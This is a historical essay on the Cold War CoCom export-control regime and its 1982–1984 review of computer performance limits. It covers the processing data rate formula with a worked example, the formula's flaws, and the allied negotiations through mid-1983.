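# The 1982–1984 CoCom list review and its performance limits for computers

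## CoCom and the computer rules in force before 1982

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal committee in Paris in which fifteen Western governments agreed what not to sell to communist countries. It began work in 1950. Between late 1982 and July 1984, its members renegotiated their rules for computers, software and telephone exchanges. The computer rules were based largely on performance. A slow machine could be sold to a Soviet or Polish buyer with few formalities, while selling the fastest required the consent of all fifteen governments. By 1982 the members had been arguing over how to define a strategic computer for more than twenty years. The definition then in force came from a review in the mid-1970s, and they had since tried and failed to update it.

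### Fifteen governments and no treaty

Seven countries started CoCom on 1 January 1950: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. These dates come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The membership was the same in 1983, when a paper that Britain's Cabinet Secretary sent to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher described it as NATO without Iceland and Spain but with Japan (Armstrong 1983). Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same products as members, stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally, though not always predictably.

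No treaty bound the members, and the founders may never have written down their understanding. American aid held the arrangement together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost 6.3 billion dollars, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about 1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and Washington had lost most of its leverage. After that, CoCom relied on what the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a briefing from the early 1980s, called a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law.

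In December 1978, when a member of the British parliament asked about the list of embargoed goods, the minister Frank Judd replied that CoCom rested on an informal understanding that barred members from disclosing exactly which countries it covered (Hansard 1978). Several governments preferred this secrecy. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because France and others would not acknowledge it publicly.

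Each government had to enforce an agreement of this kind under its own law. Britain used the *Export of Goods (Control) Order 1978*, which a minister issued under a 1939 act. The order listed goods in a schedule, marked each with a letter that stood for certain destinations, and prohibited export to those destinations without a licence. Its main provisions do not refer to CoCom. A British firm that shipped a controlled computer to Prague without a licence broke British law, and only British authorities could punish it. CoCom also depended on firms to report their planned sales and on governments to forward the applications to Paris. The CIA briefing called this reliance on self-reporting perhaps the greatest limit on the committee's effectiveness.

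CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, and this rule too was unwritten. *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* (1982), a set of discussion papers that US officials prepared during that year's quarrel with Europe over a Soviet gas pipeline, explains why nobody wanted to change it. Members other than the United States valued their veto over new controls, and they relied on the United States to take the strict position when somebody proposed to free an item from control or make an exception.

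The rule favoured the existing list, because any one government could block the addition of a new control or the removal of an old one. A member that wanted a change therefore had to offer something in return, and if the members could not agree, the existing text stayed in force, however dated it had become.

CoCom made decisions unanimously, but a member could go ahead against the others by declaring a national interest. A well-informed State Department official counted about twelve such cases in thirty years. More often, governments did not submit awkward sales to the committee, because they saw no need to or settled the matter privately with their allies. In 1982, when the United States was objecting to every case for the Soviet Union and Poland, however small, other governments licensed several of them anyway.

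### The strategic criteria

CoCom kept three lists: one for munitions, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and the Industrial List, which covered civilian goods with military uses. Nearly all the disputes were about the Industrial List. Its most important part named the goods that members would not sell without special permission. Of its two lesser parts, one covered goods that members could sell in limited quantities, and the other covered goods they could sell freely if they reported the sales and monitored how the goods were used.

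The members had agreed on three tests, called the strategic criteria, for deciding what to embargo. Armstrong's paper reproduces the version of 11 April 1978. The first test covers things designed specially for making or using modern weapons, or used mainly for that purpose in peacetime. The second covers materials and equipment that contain unique know-how and would give the communist countries significant direct help in developing and producing modern arms if they obtained them. The third covers things those countries lack, where the shortage is critical to their arms production and they could not overcome it within a reasonable time. Under all three tests, the goods also had to contribute significantly to the other side's military potential and so harm the members' security.

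A machine that only made a Soviet steelworks more efficient did not qualify for control, because general economic usefulness was not one of the tests. The United States tried to widen the criteria in January 1982, but the other members refused.

An item could meet the third test one year and fail it a few years later because Soviet industry had caught up or a neutral country had started to sell the same thing. This mattered a good deal for computers, which improved faster than most goods on the list.

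### Item 1565 and the idea of a speed limit

Computers were item 1565 on the Industrial List. CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960), the minutes of a meeting on 8 December 1959, shows how difficult it was to apply the criteria to them. The American delegate argued that computers met all three criteria because their use was primarily military, they contained unique know-how, and the Soviet bloc was short of them. He said that American firms had built more than 4,000 digital computers, and that about two thirds of these by value served military purposes. The Soviet Union had built only 400, and he concluded that it must be using the overwhelming majority for its armed forces.

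The allies did not accept that last step, which was an inference from American practice. The British delegate objected that the American text would embargo ordinary business computers, and quoted a British technical mission that had found Soviet work on industrial automation well advanced. The French delegate asked why the committee should embargo European equipment that was less up to date than Soviet equipment, and pointed to civilian uses such as railway traffic control and the development of colour film.

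The West German delegate observed that the Americans and the British had reached opposite conclusions from the same facts because nobody could easily draw a line between the military and civilian uses of one machine. He wanted a definition based on technical characteristics, which a licensing official could apply without having to judge strategy, and he suggested looking "in the direction of 'operating speed'". He disliked a British proposal to draw the line by date because it would work against countries whose computer industries had started later. The meeting ended without agreement, and the committee provisionally kept the old definition.

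In the 1970s, the United States also used speed limits to keep Britain engaged in CoCom, according to the historian Frank Cain, whose archival research the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* summarises. The British could export their slower computers to the East but had to accept strict control on the faster ones. A speed limit was easier for the two allies to agree on than a rule about use, because they could raise or lower it until both accepted it. By July 1978 the approach was settled enough for Judd to tell parliament that the restrictions on computers concerned performance and capacity, technology, and the buyer's intended use (Hansard, 1978).

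### Four ways to treat a sale

CoCom members treated the sale of a computer to an Eastern buyer in one of four ways. The least restricted machines were decontrolled, meaning that members had removed them from the embargo and they needed no strategic export licence. Next were machines under national discretion, which were on the list but which the exporter's own government could license without first asking the other members. For these sales, CoCom's list required the government to satisfy itself that equipment of that type was used primarily for non-strategic purposes, and that the number and kind of machines were normal for the buyer's stated purpose.

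Favourable consideration was stricter than national discretion. The other members reviewed a sale in advance but were expected to allow it if the buyer was civilian. Everything else on the list needed a general exception, a one-time permission that required the consent of every member.

Representatives met in Paris once a week to consider requests for exceptions. They were supposed to answer within 18 days. If they didn't, the deadline was automatically extended by two weeks, and then by a week at a time if the applicant agreed to wait. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up between half and two thirds of the total in each year from 1973. The United States had the strictest national controls but also made the most requests, because its firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers.

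The committee rarely refused requests. In 1977 it turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The embargo was stricter than these figures suggest, because governments often did not submit difficult cases to the committee. Delays also restricted trade. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests that other members had submitted to the United States in 1977, and found that it reserved its opinion on more cases, and for longer, than any other member. Its delegation in Paris often could not explain why. European exporters sometimes suspected that the United States was using delays to hold up the competition, although officials increasingly attributed them to the number of American agencies that had to agree.

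The difference between the treatments therefore mattered a great deal to a computer firm. Under national discretion, the firm dealt only with its own government. Under a general exception, it waited for fifteen governments, one of which was habitually slow. When negotiators argued over whether to set a limit a few million bits per second higher, the outcome determined how many machines would avoid that wait.

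### The American decision of 1974

By the early 1980s, CoCom reviewed its lists every three to four years, and each review usually lasted about ten months. For the 1979 review, members had to submit proposals at least four months before the start and were to submit counterproposals later, preferably 45 to 60 days before the start. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and the revised list took effect 60 days after members accepted it. In Washington, interagency groups of technical specialists studied each item's potential military uses, who else made it, and whether a buyer could reverse-engineer it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this interagency structure tended to disappear between reviews, which could delay the next American position.

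President Nixon set the US position for the 1974 computer review. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), or NSDM 247, recorded his decisions on computer exports to communist countries on 14 March. It used the processing data rate (PDR), CoCom's measure of a computer's speed in millions of bits processed per second. Until then, a simplified procedure called "easy access" had covered machines with a PDR of up to 8 million bits per second. Nixon raised the ceiling to 32 million and renamed the procedure the "Special Administrative Exception". Anything faster would need a case-by-case review and a demonstrably peaceful use.

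The memorandum's attachment, in a file from the CIA's records titled *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), describes how the procedure was to work. The exporter's government would submit the sale to CoCom, and approval would follow automatically after 28 days. A member could delay a sale under an ordinary exception request by not responding, but under this procedure the sale would go ahead anyway.

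In exchange, the buyer had to sign a statement promising peaceful use, give the seller's staff access to the computer, and report any significant change in the facts. The seller's representatives would visit the site every month, or every quarter for the slower machines in the range, to check that the computer was still there and still doing the approved work. In addition to the speed limit, the attachment capped main memory at 4.72 million bits, or about 590 kilobytes.

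It is doubtful that such safeguards could catch a determined cheat. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some European businessmen were sceptical because it was difficult to act against a buyer who had broken a signed promise, and even harder to detect a diversion from civil to military use. An American official admitted that the statements might have limited effect, but said of receiving them that "it makes us feel good".

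NSDM 247 restricted the means of making computers more tightly than the finished machines. It kept restrictions on computer technology, production facilities and specialised programs. Where it allowed sales of production technology, the systems an Eastern plant could assemble with it were to have a PDR of no more than 8 million, a quarter of the limit for complete systems sold to the same country. Simple electromechanical peripherals and most spare parts for them were to be removed from the embargo.

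The memorandum also ended the stricter treatment of China, which would now face the same computer controls as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A week earlier, the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974) had kept the existing demands for information about end use and extended them to Chinese buyers. This equal treatment lasted until October 1976, when the President approved the sale to China of a computer system from the American firm Control Data. According to the notice of his decision, the terms met neither the safeguards nor the equal-treatment rule of NSDM 247, but the Secretary of State had judged the sale to be in the US foreign policy interest. The notice also stated that the sale set no precedent.

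### What CoCom adopted, and when

NSDM 247 bound only American officials. It directed them to prepare a position for "the 1974 COCOM computer list review", and its attachment left some figures to be determined, including the speed and memory limits for the lower tier of sales, the ordinary administrative exceptions. The figure of 32 million bits per second is therefore the American position just before the talks. It may not be the limit that fifteen governments then wrote into item 1565, because any one of them could have insisted on a different figure, and CoCom published neither its list nor the debates behind it.

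Accounts of the old computer rules give two dates, 1974 and 1976, because of the gap between the American decision and the finished list. The United States settled its position in 1974, and the review opened that year. The talks ran on into 1975, and the resulting list dates from March 1976, which is therefore the right date for the rules themselves. Such a lag was normal. The previous review took place in 1971 and led to a list of September 1972.

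The new list had 149 entries, compared with 151 in 1972 and a peak of 285 during the Korean War. By then, members made most of their changes by rewriting the technical descriptions within entries to keep up with new products, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much a review changed the list.

### The failed revision of 1978

The next review should have brought item 1565 up to date. In 1978 the United States proposed adding a sub-item on special signal processing, aimed at array transform processors, which perform the same calculation on long series of measurements. Oil companies used them to turn seismic echoes into a picture of the rock below, and navies used them to detect submarines against the noise of the sea. The American case was fairly strong on the strategic criteria, since the military use was specific and the equipment was more specialised than an office computer.

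CoCom did not agree to the tighter rule for signal processing. According to *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, the main reason was that the United States would not relax the controls on general-purpose computers in return. The other members wanted to sell ordinary commercial machines, which had become faster since 1976 and often exceeded the old limits. CoCom decisions had to be unanimous, and each side blocked the change the other wanted, so the 1976 computer entry stayed in force.

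The United States could achieve little by acting alone. In July 1978 President Carter refused Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky and the harassment of Americans in Moscow. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract went to a French company.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, a new agreement on computers became even less likely. The allies accepted an American proposal to stop granting general exceptions for the Soviet Union, but they did so as a matter of practice, without formally recording it, and with escape clauses. One clause covered goods that protected Western access to vital commodities, and the United States gave the example of a computer to regulate the flow of gas in the Orenburg pipeline.

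The United States applied the policy more strictly than its partners did. It refused parts for equipment that its firms had already delivered, and it examined sales to Eastern Europe more rigorously than before. American computer makers lost substantial markets there to Siemens and other European companies. In December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, the United States stopped issuing any licences for the Soviet Union, including for goods that CoCom's rules left to national discretion.

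The computer limits were six years old, and the European governments had growing sales to protect. The United States wanted tighter controls but still needed every member's consent. In 1982 it proposed controls on array processors again, although its officials warned that the other members might again ask for freer trade in general-purpose computers in return.

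## How a computer's performance was measured

Most of the limits the allies argued over were processing data rates. A single number suited a committee that had to decide unanimously, because negotiators could raise or lower it and officials could apply it without making strategic judgments. It could also save work. President Nixon's 1974 memorandum, a copy of which is in the CIA's files, directed officials to simplify computer licensing and proposed automatic approval based on performance levels that exporters could check in advance.

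### The formula

The US regulations defined the processing data rate (PDR) in Advisory Note 16 to entry 1565A, the American counterpart of CoCom's item 1565. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), a report for the US government's standards institute, describes the calculation in words and quotes many of the definitions. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988) contain matching definitions and also give the weights. The definitions had evolved over 15 to 20 years, so a calculation from 1982 may have differed in detail.

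The PDR was the number of bits in a typical instruction and its data, divided by the time the processor took to carry out the instruction. An exporter calculated this rate twice, once for fixed-point arithmetic (in practice, mostly whole numbers) and once for a mixture that included floating-point arithmetic, in which each number has an exponent, as in scientific notation. The higher rate was the machine's PDR.

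Each rate is a fraction, with bits on the top line and time on the bottom line. For the fixed-point rate, Rx, the two lines are:

Top line: 0.85 niax + 0.15 nimx + 0.55 nox

Bottom line: 0.85 tax + 0.15 tmx

For the floating-point rate, Rf, they are:

Top line: 0.85 nix + 0.15 nif + 0.40 nox + 0.15 nof

Bottom line: 0.85 tax + 0.09 taf + 0.06 tmf

Symbols beginning with n are numbers of bits, and those beginning with t are times. If the times are in microseconds, the result is in millions of bits per second.

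The weights describe a hypothetical workload. In the first formula, 85 of every 100 operations are additions and 15 are multiplications. In the second, 85 are fixed-point additions, 9 are floating-point additions and 6 are floating-point multiplications. If a machine had no fixed-point instructions, the floating-point values replaced the fixed-point ones. If it had no floating-point instructions, Rf was zero.

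The definitions also specified which lengths and times to use. The instruction length was that of the shortest suitable instruction that could directly address all of main memory. The operand length (the length of the numbers in the calculation) was the shortest the machine offered, but at least 16 bits for fixed-point numbers and 30 bits for floating-point numbers.

The execution time was the manufacturer's published time for the fastest suitable instruction, with the instruction and its data already in the fastest part of memory. If the manufacturer published only a maximum and a minimum, the exporter added the maximum to twice the minimum and divided the sum by three. The method did not require running a program or having access to the machine.

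### A worked example

This example uses an imaginary minicomputer with the word lengths of the PDP-11, a family that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1970. According to Datapro Research Corporation's *DEC PDP-11 Family* (1980), a PDP-11 instruction was 16 bits long, with another 16 bits if it included an address. Fixed-point numbers had 8 or 16 bits, and the shorter floating-point format had 32. The imaginary machine has no more memory than a 16-bit address can reach, and its execution times are invented.

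| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nix | Bits in a fixed-point instruction (niax for addition, nimx for multiplication) | 32 |
| nif | Bits in a floating-point instruction | 32 |
| nox | Bits in a fixed-point operand | 16 |
| nof | Bits in a floating-point operand | 32 |
| tax | Time for a fixed-point addition | 2 microseconds |
| tmx | Time for a fixed-point multiplication | 8 microseconds |
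| taf | Time for a floating-point addition | 6 microseconds |
| tmf | Time for a floating-point multiplication | 10 microseconds |

The fixed-point operand counts as 16 bits even though the machine can also add 8-bit numbers, because 16 is the minimum. If the maker lists the time for a fixed-point addition only as a range from 1.5 to 3 microseconds, the rule gives (3 + 2 × 1.5) ÷ 3, or 2 microseconds.

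For the fixed-point rate, the numerator is 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.55 × 16, or 40.8 bits. The denominator is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 8, or 2.9 microseconds. Rx is therefore 14.1 million bits per second.

For the floating-point rate, the numerator is 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.40 × 16 + 0.15 × 32, or 43.2 bits. The denominator is 0.85 × 2 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.06 × 10, or 2.84 microseconds. Dividing the two gives an Rf of 15.2 million bits per second. This is the higher rate, so it is the machine's PDR.

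If the maker sold the same machine without its floating-point instructions, Rf would be zero and the PDR would fall to 14.1 million. This small change could matter because, under the 1984 agreement, 15 million was the upper end of a band that governments could license at national discretion.

Instruction length strongly affects the measured rate. Of the 40.8 bits in the fixed-point calculation, 32 come from the instruction and 8.8 from the data. If the machine used 48-bit instructions and did the same sums in the same time, its fixed-point rate would rise from 14.1 to 19.6 million, even though it would do no more work for the user.

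A PDR can be roughly converted to instructions per second, although the two measures are different. In a report on a later change to the limits for China, Tech Monitor equated a PDR of 550 million with about 17 million instructions per second on one kind of 32-bit processor. At that ratio, the imaginary minicomputer would carry out about half a million instructions per second.

### Limits on memory, disks and tapes

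The PDR measured only the central processor. A fast processor is of little use for large problems if it has little memory or waits for slow disks, and a slow one can still manage a large database. The rules therefore set separate limits on the other parts of a system, and a machine had to meet every limit that applied to it.

HK Historical Laws' copy of the 1988 Hong Kong regulations gives a PDR limit of 15 million and a memory limit of 9.8 million bits (about 1.2 megabytes) for a computer incorporated in other equipment. The system could have one disk drive, with limits of 200 million bits (25 megabytes) of storage, 5.5 million bits transferred per second and 40 accesses per second. Another provision excluded machines with a microprocessor whose word length or bus (the set of lines that carries data between the parts of a computer) was wider than 16 bits. An older version of the computer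 entry had also limited the combined traffic on the processor's bus and its input and output to 10.8 million bits per second.

A disk's maximum bit transfer rate was the number of bits on a track, multiplied by the number of tracks it could read at once and divided by the time of one rotation. The exporter then compared the disks' combined rate with that of their control unit and took the smaller. A control unit without rotational position sensing, a feature that tracks where the disk is in its rotation, counted at only two thirds of its full rate. A unit with one channel and a disk of 7 million bits per second would thus count as 7 million with the feature and 4.7 million without it, so only the unit without it would fall under 5.5 million.

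The US position of 1974 would have allowed twelve tape drives at 1.5 million bits per second in the upper tier of sales, and remote communications at 9,600 bits per second. The 1988 rules on software still used a limit of twelve tape drives to decide which operating systems were free of control. They also limited each drive to 1,600 bits per inch of track, 200 inches per second and 2.6 million bits per second. With eight data bits across the tape, the first two figures give 2.56 million bits per second, just under the third. The limit for all the drives combined was 5.2 million bits per second, so a system could have twelve drives but could run only two of them at full speed.

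A machine could pass one test and fail another. Datapro's *DEC VAX-11/780* (1980) describes a supermini sold with between 128 kilobytes and 2 megabytes of memory. With one megabyte, or about 8 million bits, it would have met the limit of 9.8 million. With two megabytes it would have failed, although its processor, and therefore its PDR, was the same. Each of its high-speed disk connections could carry up to 16 million bits per second, and a disk using that full capacity would also have failed. The faster of its tape drives, which ran at 125 inches per second with 1,600 bits per inch, would have passed because it transferred only 1.6 million bits per second.

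The smallest computers also had to meet two limits. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*, reported that when the United States put the 1984 agreement into effect, a computer was exempt from licensing only if its PDR was below 2 million and its memory was no more than 1.15 million bits.

### What the PDR measured badly

The formula suited a processor that fetched one instruction from a single memory and carried it out before fetching the next. By 1989 many computers did not work like this. Lawrence concluded that the definitions did not appear to give a meaningful result for some commonly used designs. Some of her examples were newer than the 1984 agreement, but the VAX-11/780 and several PDP-11 models already had a cache by 1980.

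A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. The US text of October 1987 based execution times on the cache, as if the processor always found what it needed there. Real programs sometimes need data that is not in the cache. In Digital's figures for the PDP-11/60, the processor found its data there between 77 and 92 per cent of the time. The Hong Kong text corrected for this with a fixed table of assumed success rates, which were 100 per cent for a 64-kilobyte cache, 85 per cent for 8 kilobytes and 75 per cent for 4 kilobytes.

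If an addition takes 2 microseconds from an 8-kilobyte cache and 4 microseconds from main memory, it counts as 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 4, or 2.3 microseconds, under the Hong Kong rule and 2 microseconds under the US text. The same machine could therefore have a lower PDR under the Hong Kong rule than under the US text.

It was also unclear whether registers, the few storage locations inside the processor, counted as main storage. If they did not, a machine that relied on many registers instead of a cache could get a misleadingly low PDR. If they did, an exporter might combine the short time of an instruction that used only registers with the greater length of an instruction that addressed memory. The Department of Defense had drafted a *PDR Handbook* with worked examples to settle such questions, but the draft treated registers as main storage in one example and not in another.

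The handbook did not settle how to rate pipelines either. A pipelined processor starts one operation before finishing the previous one, so the time per operation depends on how long the analyst assumes the stream of operations will run without a break. Lawrence reworked one of the handbook's examples assuming maximum overlap and got an execution time 25 per cent shorter. If all the times in the formula fell by that much, the PDR would rise by a third.

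Even the length of a number was debatable. One machine in the handbook could add 16-bit numbers but converted them internally to 32 bits, and the handbook's calculation used 32. Lawrence thought 16 would have been equally reasonable. For the imaginary minicomputer above, this choice would change the fixed-point rate from 14.1 to 17.1 million. The formula also did not account for especially high speed on long numbers, which matter most in many scientific calculations, and it excluded all work other than arithmetic.

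The largest errors concerned parallel machines. If several processors shared a main memory, the exporter took the highest PDR and added 75 per cent of the PDR of each of the others. Two of the imaginary minicomputer's processors sharing a memory would have a total of 26.6 million. If the processors did not share a memory, each counted as a separate computer. Some licensing rules also limited the combined PDR of all the processors in a sale, but others did not.

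Lawrence illustrated this with the limits for China in the US rules of October 1987, which the government had revised by the time she wrote. A system could have either a total PDR of 155 million and 72 million bits of memory, or a total PDR of 100 million and 134.5 million bits. Her first example was a machine with sixteen processors, each with a PDR of 88 million and 8 million bits of its own memory. Because each processor counted separately, the system had a PDR of 88 million and 128 million bits of memory, which met the second pair of limits.

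Her second machine had only two of the same processors, which shared 80 million bits of memory. Its total PDR was 88 + 0.75 × 88, or 154 million. This was just under the first PDR limit, but the machine had too much memory for that option. Its memory was within the second limit, but its PDR was too high. The rules would have blocked this two-processor machine and allowed one with 16.

Array processors that apply one instruction to many numbers at once did not fit the definitions. The formula assumed that the instruction and its data were both in the processor's fastest memory. In a typical large array machine, a control unit sends the instruction to dozens or thousands of simple processing elements, which find the data in their own memories. Lawrence doubted whether these elements counted as central processing units. The United States had wanted a separate rule for array processors since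 1978, and the PDR would have been a poor substitute.

### The benchmark proposal of 1988

The Commerce Department's export office had already asked whether it could replace the floating-point part of the formula with tests on real machines. Six specialists, from NASA, four national laboratories and the National Bureau of Standards, met in April 1988 to choose the tests. Bailey, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations*, recommended four:

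- The whole system solves 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. The manufacturer can use any method, provided that the answer is correct.
- One processor carries out simple floating-point operations on lists of numbers, typically between 10 and 1,000 items long.
- One processor runs five short programs that work on single numbers instead of lists. The score is the average of its best three results.
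- One processor carries out logical operations, such as AND and OR, on lists of 64-bit words.

One proposal was to set a separate limit for each test. A single score has to give each kind of operation a weight, and the right weights depend on the program. A licensing office often does not know what program a foreign buyer will run, so the fixed mixture in the processing data rate (PDR), 85 additions to 15 other operations, was a guess about the buyer's work. At Los Alamos, as much as 30 per cent of supercomputing could be work on single numbers, and many of the operations on lists were not floating-point.

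The committee also argued that export officials should assume a machine would run at its maximum performance. An ordinary customer wants to know a machine's typical performance, but a government wants to limit the most an adversary could get out of it, and the buyer has presumably chosen a machine that suits its purpose. For a system with several processors, the committee therefore multiplied the result for one processor by the number of processors, assuming that they did not slow each other down.

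This would have ended the 25 per cent discount for shared memory. Bailey and colleagues thought the discount was arguably unfair to makers of machines with separate memories, which got no discount even though they could be very hard to program well. That complaint was reasonable when limits applied to the sum of all the processors in a sale, but the China rule in Lawrence's example was far too lenient on such machines.

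All six agreed on the tests for single processors. Two were uneasy about multiplying the single-processor result by the number of processors, because in some fields the worst case is rare and far from the average. They preferred to run a copy of the test on every processor at once and measure the result. The committee left out array machines, which it thought needed a separate study.

Benchmarks would have answered many of Lawrence's questions about caches and pipelines, since a test measures their effect directly. They would also have cost more than the PDR, which an official could work out with only a manual and a calculator. Someone would have had to adapt the programs to each new machine, run them and check the results, and the committee suggested that independent laboratories do this work.

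Lawrence recommended that the government revise the definitions for modern designs or, failing that, publish general interpretations. She also wanted it to write down the reasons behind each rule so that officials could apply the rule to machines its drafters had not foreseen. Governments continued to prefer a single figure. Composite theoretical performance replaced the PDR in the early 1990s, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced that with adjusted peak performance.

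### Speed and military use

Even a better measure of speed would not have shown what a buyer meant to do with a computer, since the same machine could calculate both wages and missile trajectories. The PDR formula also left out the logical operations in the committee's fourth test, although these can be a large part of a scientific machine's work.

The negotiators dealt with this partly by adding conditions in words. After the 1984 agreement took effect, *Aviation Week* asked William Archey, the acting assistant secretary of commerce, whether computers with a PDR between 5 and 15 million could now be exported freely. According to Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Archey would not say yes and replied that officials had to look at each model: whether it was "ruggedized", or built to survive rough conditions, whether it had a hard disk, and what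 other equipment came with it. His colleague Dan Hoydysh said the new controls left more to interpretation than the old ones because they relied on terms such as "ruggedized" and "embedded", whose definitions were "in words, not in numbers".

Archey said that even a sale at national discretion was supposed to go ahead only if the end user was purely civilian. The previous year, the United States had shown other members that some buyers of machines in the less restricted categories were military.

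## How the allies bargained, 1982 to July 1984

### The high-level meeting of January 1982

The Reagan administration first pressed its allies for a stronger embargo at the Ottawa summit in July 1981. At its request, CoCom's members held a high-level meeting in January 1982, where the American delegation proposed amending the strategic criteria to cover equipment and technology that affected the military balance less directly. Armstrong (1983), in the British government file *Chancellor's Papers on COCOM and Other Defence Matters*, reports that the other members overwhelmingly rejected this. If they had accepted it, the United States could have argued that a computer belonged on the list because it helped Soviet industry in general. Instead, its proposals on computers still had to pass the 1978 tests.

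The allies had given a similar answer after the invasion of Afghanistan. At that time, the United States had suggested informal consultations on Soviet projects with more than $100 million of Western input in "defense priority industries". The allies replied that $100 million was not a strategic criterion. They preferred CoCom's formal reviews of individual sales, in which each ally had a veto.

The January meeting agreed on a programme of work. The members would update the lists in the coming review, deal first with the technologies that most worried the United States, speed up CoCom's procedures and improve enforcement. They would strengthen controls on "really critical" goods and lift them on goods that were no longer critical. The programme gave a mandate both to the Americans, who wanted new controls, and to the Europeans, who wanted old ones removed.

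Even uncontroversial changes were slow, because governments held up one change to secure another. By September 1982 CoCom had nearly settled a rule on technology related to goods already on the list and needed only Britain's confirmation. According to *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, Britain was withholding it until CoCom adopted a procedure to reduce delays. The US Defense Department was blocking that procedure until the other members agreed to modernise CoCom's communications. Britain had introduced the technology controls by July 1983.

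### The pipeline quarrel and its settlement

By the summer of 1982 the allies were also quarrelling about a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, for which European firms had contracts to supply equipment. After the Polish government imposed martial law, the United States restricted American exports for the pipeline. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The Europeans objected most to the effect on contracts they had already signed. Thatcher believed that "once you have got a deal, you have to keep it, short of war".

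The quarrel affected CoCom as well. Britain vetoed an American proposal to add clad steel technology to the list. On 19 August France approved a sale of telephone switching equipment to the Soviet Union without submitting it to the committee.

In September American officials drew up terms for a settlement. The United States would lift the retroactive part of its sanctions if the allies agreed to embargo important oil and gas equipment, restrain credit to the Soviet Union, look for other sources of energy, and reaffirm and expand their commitment to improving CoCom. For the list review, the officials wanted agreement by December on nine groups of goods, including robotics, gas turbine engines, printed circuit board technology and spacecraft. Computers were not among the nine, and the officials expected agreement on computer hardware, software and telephone switching to take longer and to require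 changes in opening positions. But they wanted the allies to agree on an upper limit for the computer systems that members could approve for export to the Warsaw Pact.

The settlement later that year was based on the "Shultz non-paper", an informal text named after the American secretary of state, George Shultz. It committed Britain to take a full part in CoCom's work to strengthen existing controls, chiefly through the list review that began in late 1982, and in a CoCom study of "other high technology", including oil and gas equipment, whose transfer could harm Western security.

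David Goodall, the Cabinet Office official who chaired the British committee on strategic exports, saw the study as another way for the Americans to reach the goal they had missed in January. If the Europeans argued that an item did not meet the strategic criteria, the United States could try to control it through the study instead. Goodall described the British task in the study as "damage limitation". CoCom later postponed detailed discussion of the American oil and gas proposals until January 1984 so that they would not delay the list review.

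### The British negotiating plan

Goodall wrote to ministers in February 1983 that the review would last well into 1984, instead of the usual ten months, because of the number and scope of the proposals, most of which were American. Many were so broadly worded that they would embargo non-strategic goods, in some cases deliberately.

Computers and software, including switching, were the most important item on which the United States and the other members disagreed widely. The others thought the American proposal went well beyond what security required. Goodall expected compromise proposals in the spring and no agreement before the autumn. The members did not agree until the following summer.

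His advice reflected a worry about American retaliation. Britain received more than it gave in its defence, nuclear, intelligence and technological exchanges with the United States, and another bitter dispute could put them at risk. He also feared that if CoCom frustrated the Americans too much, they would impose controls of their own, as they had over the pipeline. British negotiators were therefore to judge each proposal on its merits, using Britain's own intelligence, and to support the good ones vigorously. They were also to help on procedure where this required no concessions.

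The British were to stay close to their European Community partners. Goodall expected France and West Germany to be negative on all the main issues, and advised that "we should exploit this fact to avoid exposing or isolating ourselves". Britain could thus let others raise the objections it shared. Thatcher's defence secretary was content with the plan.

The positions on other items show how far the British judged proposals on their merits. They accepted controls on electronic-grade silicon after the Americans exempted the lower grades. They disputed a proposal on pressure pipes for submarines because their intelligence suggested that Soviet industry was better at making the pipes than the Americans believed.

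Commercial interests also shaped Britain's positions. Britain would accept the proposal on aircraft engines if it exempted Rolls-Royce engines already under contract to Romania. It strongly opposed a temporary ban on exporting know-how for robotics, which the government was promoting as a growth industry with an important market in Eastern Europe. No British firm had an interest in selling floating dry docks, and Britain was willing to support a ban on them if a consensus developed, despite widespread objections that they fell outside the strategic criteria.

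### The first round

In the spring of 1983, an informal working group on computers put together a composite draft, and the talks went reasonably well, but they slowed in the summer. By late July the first round had ended with computers, robotics, automated industrial control systems and gas turbines unresolved, and more than half of the task remained.

The members had made progress elsewhere, agreeing on tighter controls for printed circuit boards and new ones for ceramics and spacecraft. At a second high-level meeting, in April, they had decided to introduce such controls in the autumn instead of waiting for the rest of the list. They also agreed to stop controlling lead azide, a chemical used in detonators, because the Soviet bloc could make it just as well.

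On several other items only one or two governments were holding out. According to Armstrong's file, these were the Netherlands on machinery to make ceramics, the Netherlands and Norway on floating docks, France on aircraft engines, and France and Japan on vanadium, a metal used in superconducting wire. Computers were much harder to settle because the United States disagreed with everyone else.

Britain had tried to link the two kinds of problem. In February Goodall said it would be difficult to accept the proposal on circuit boards before CoCom settled the related part of the computer item. By July Britain had accepted the circuit board controls anyway, and so lost one of its means of pressure.

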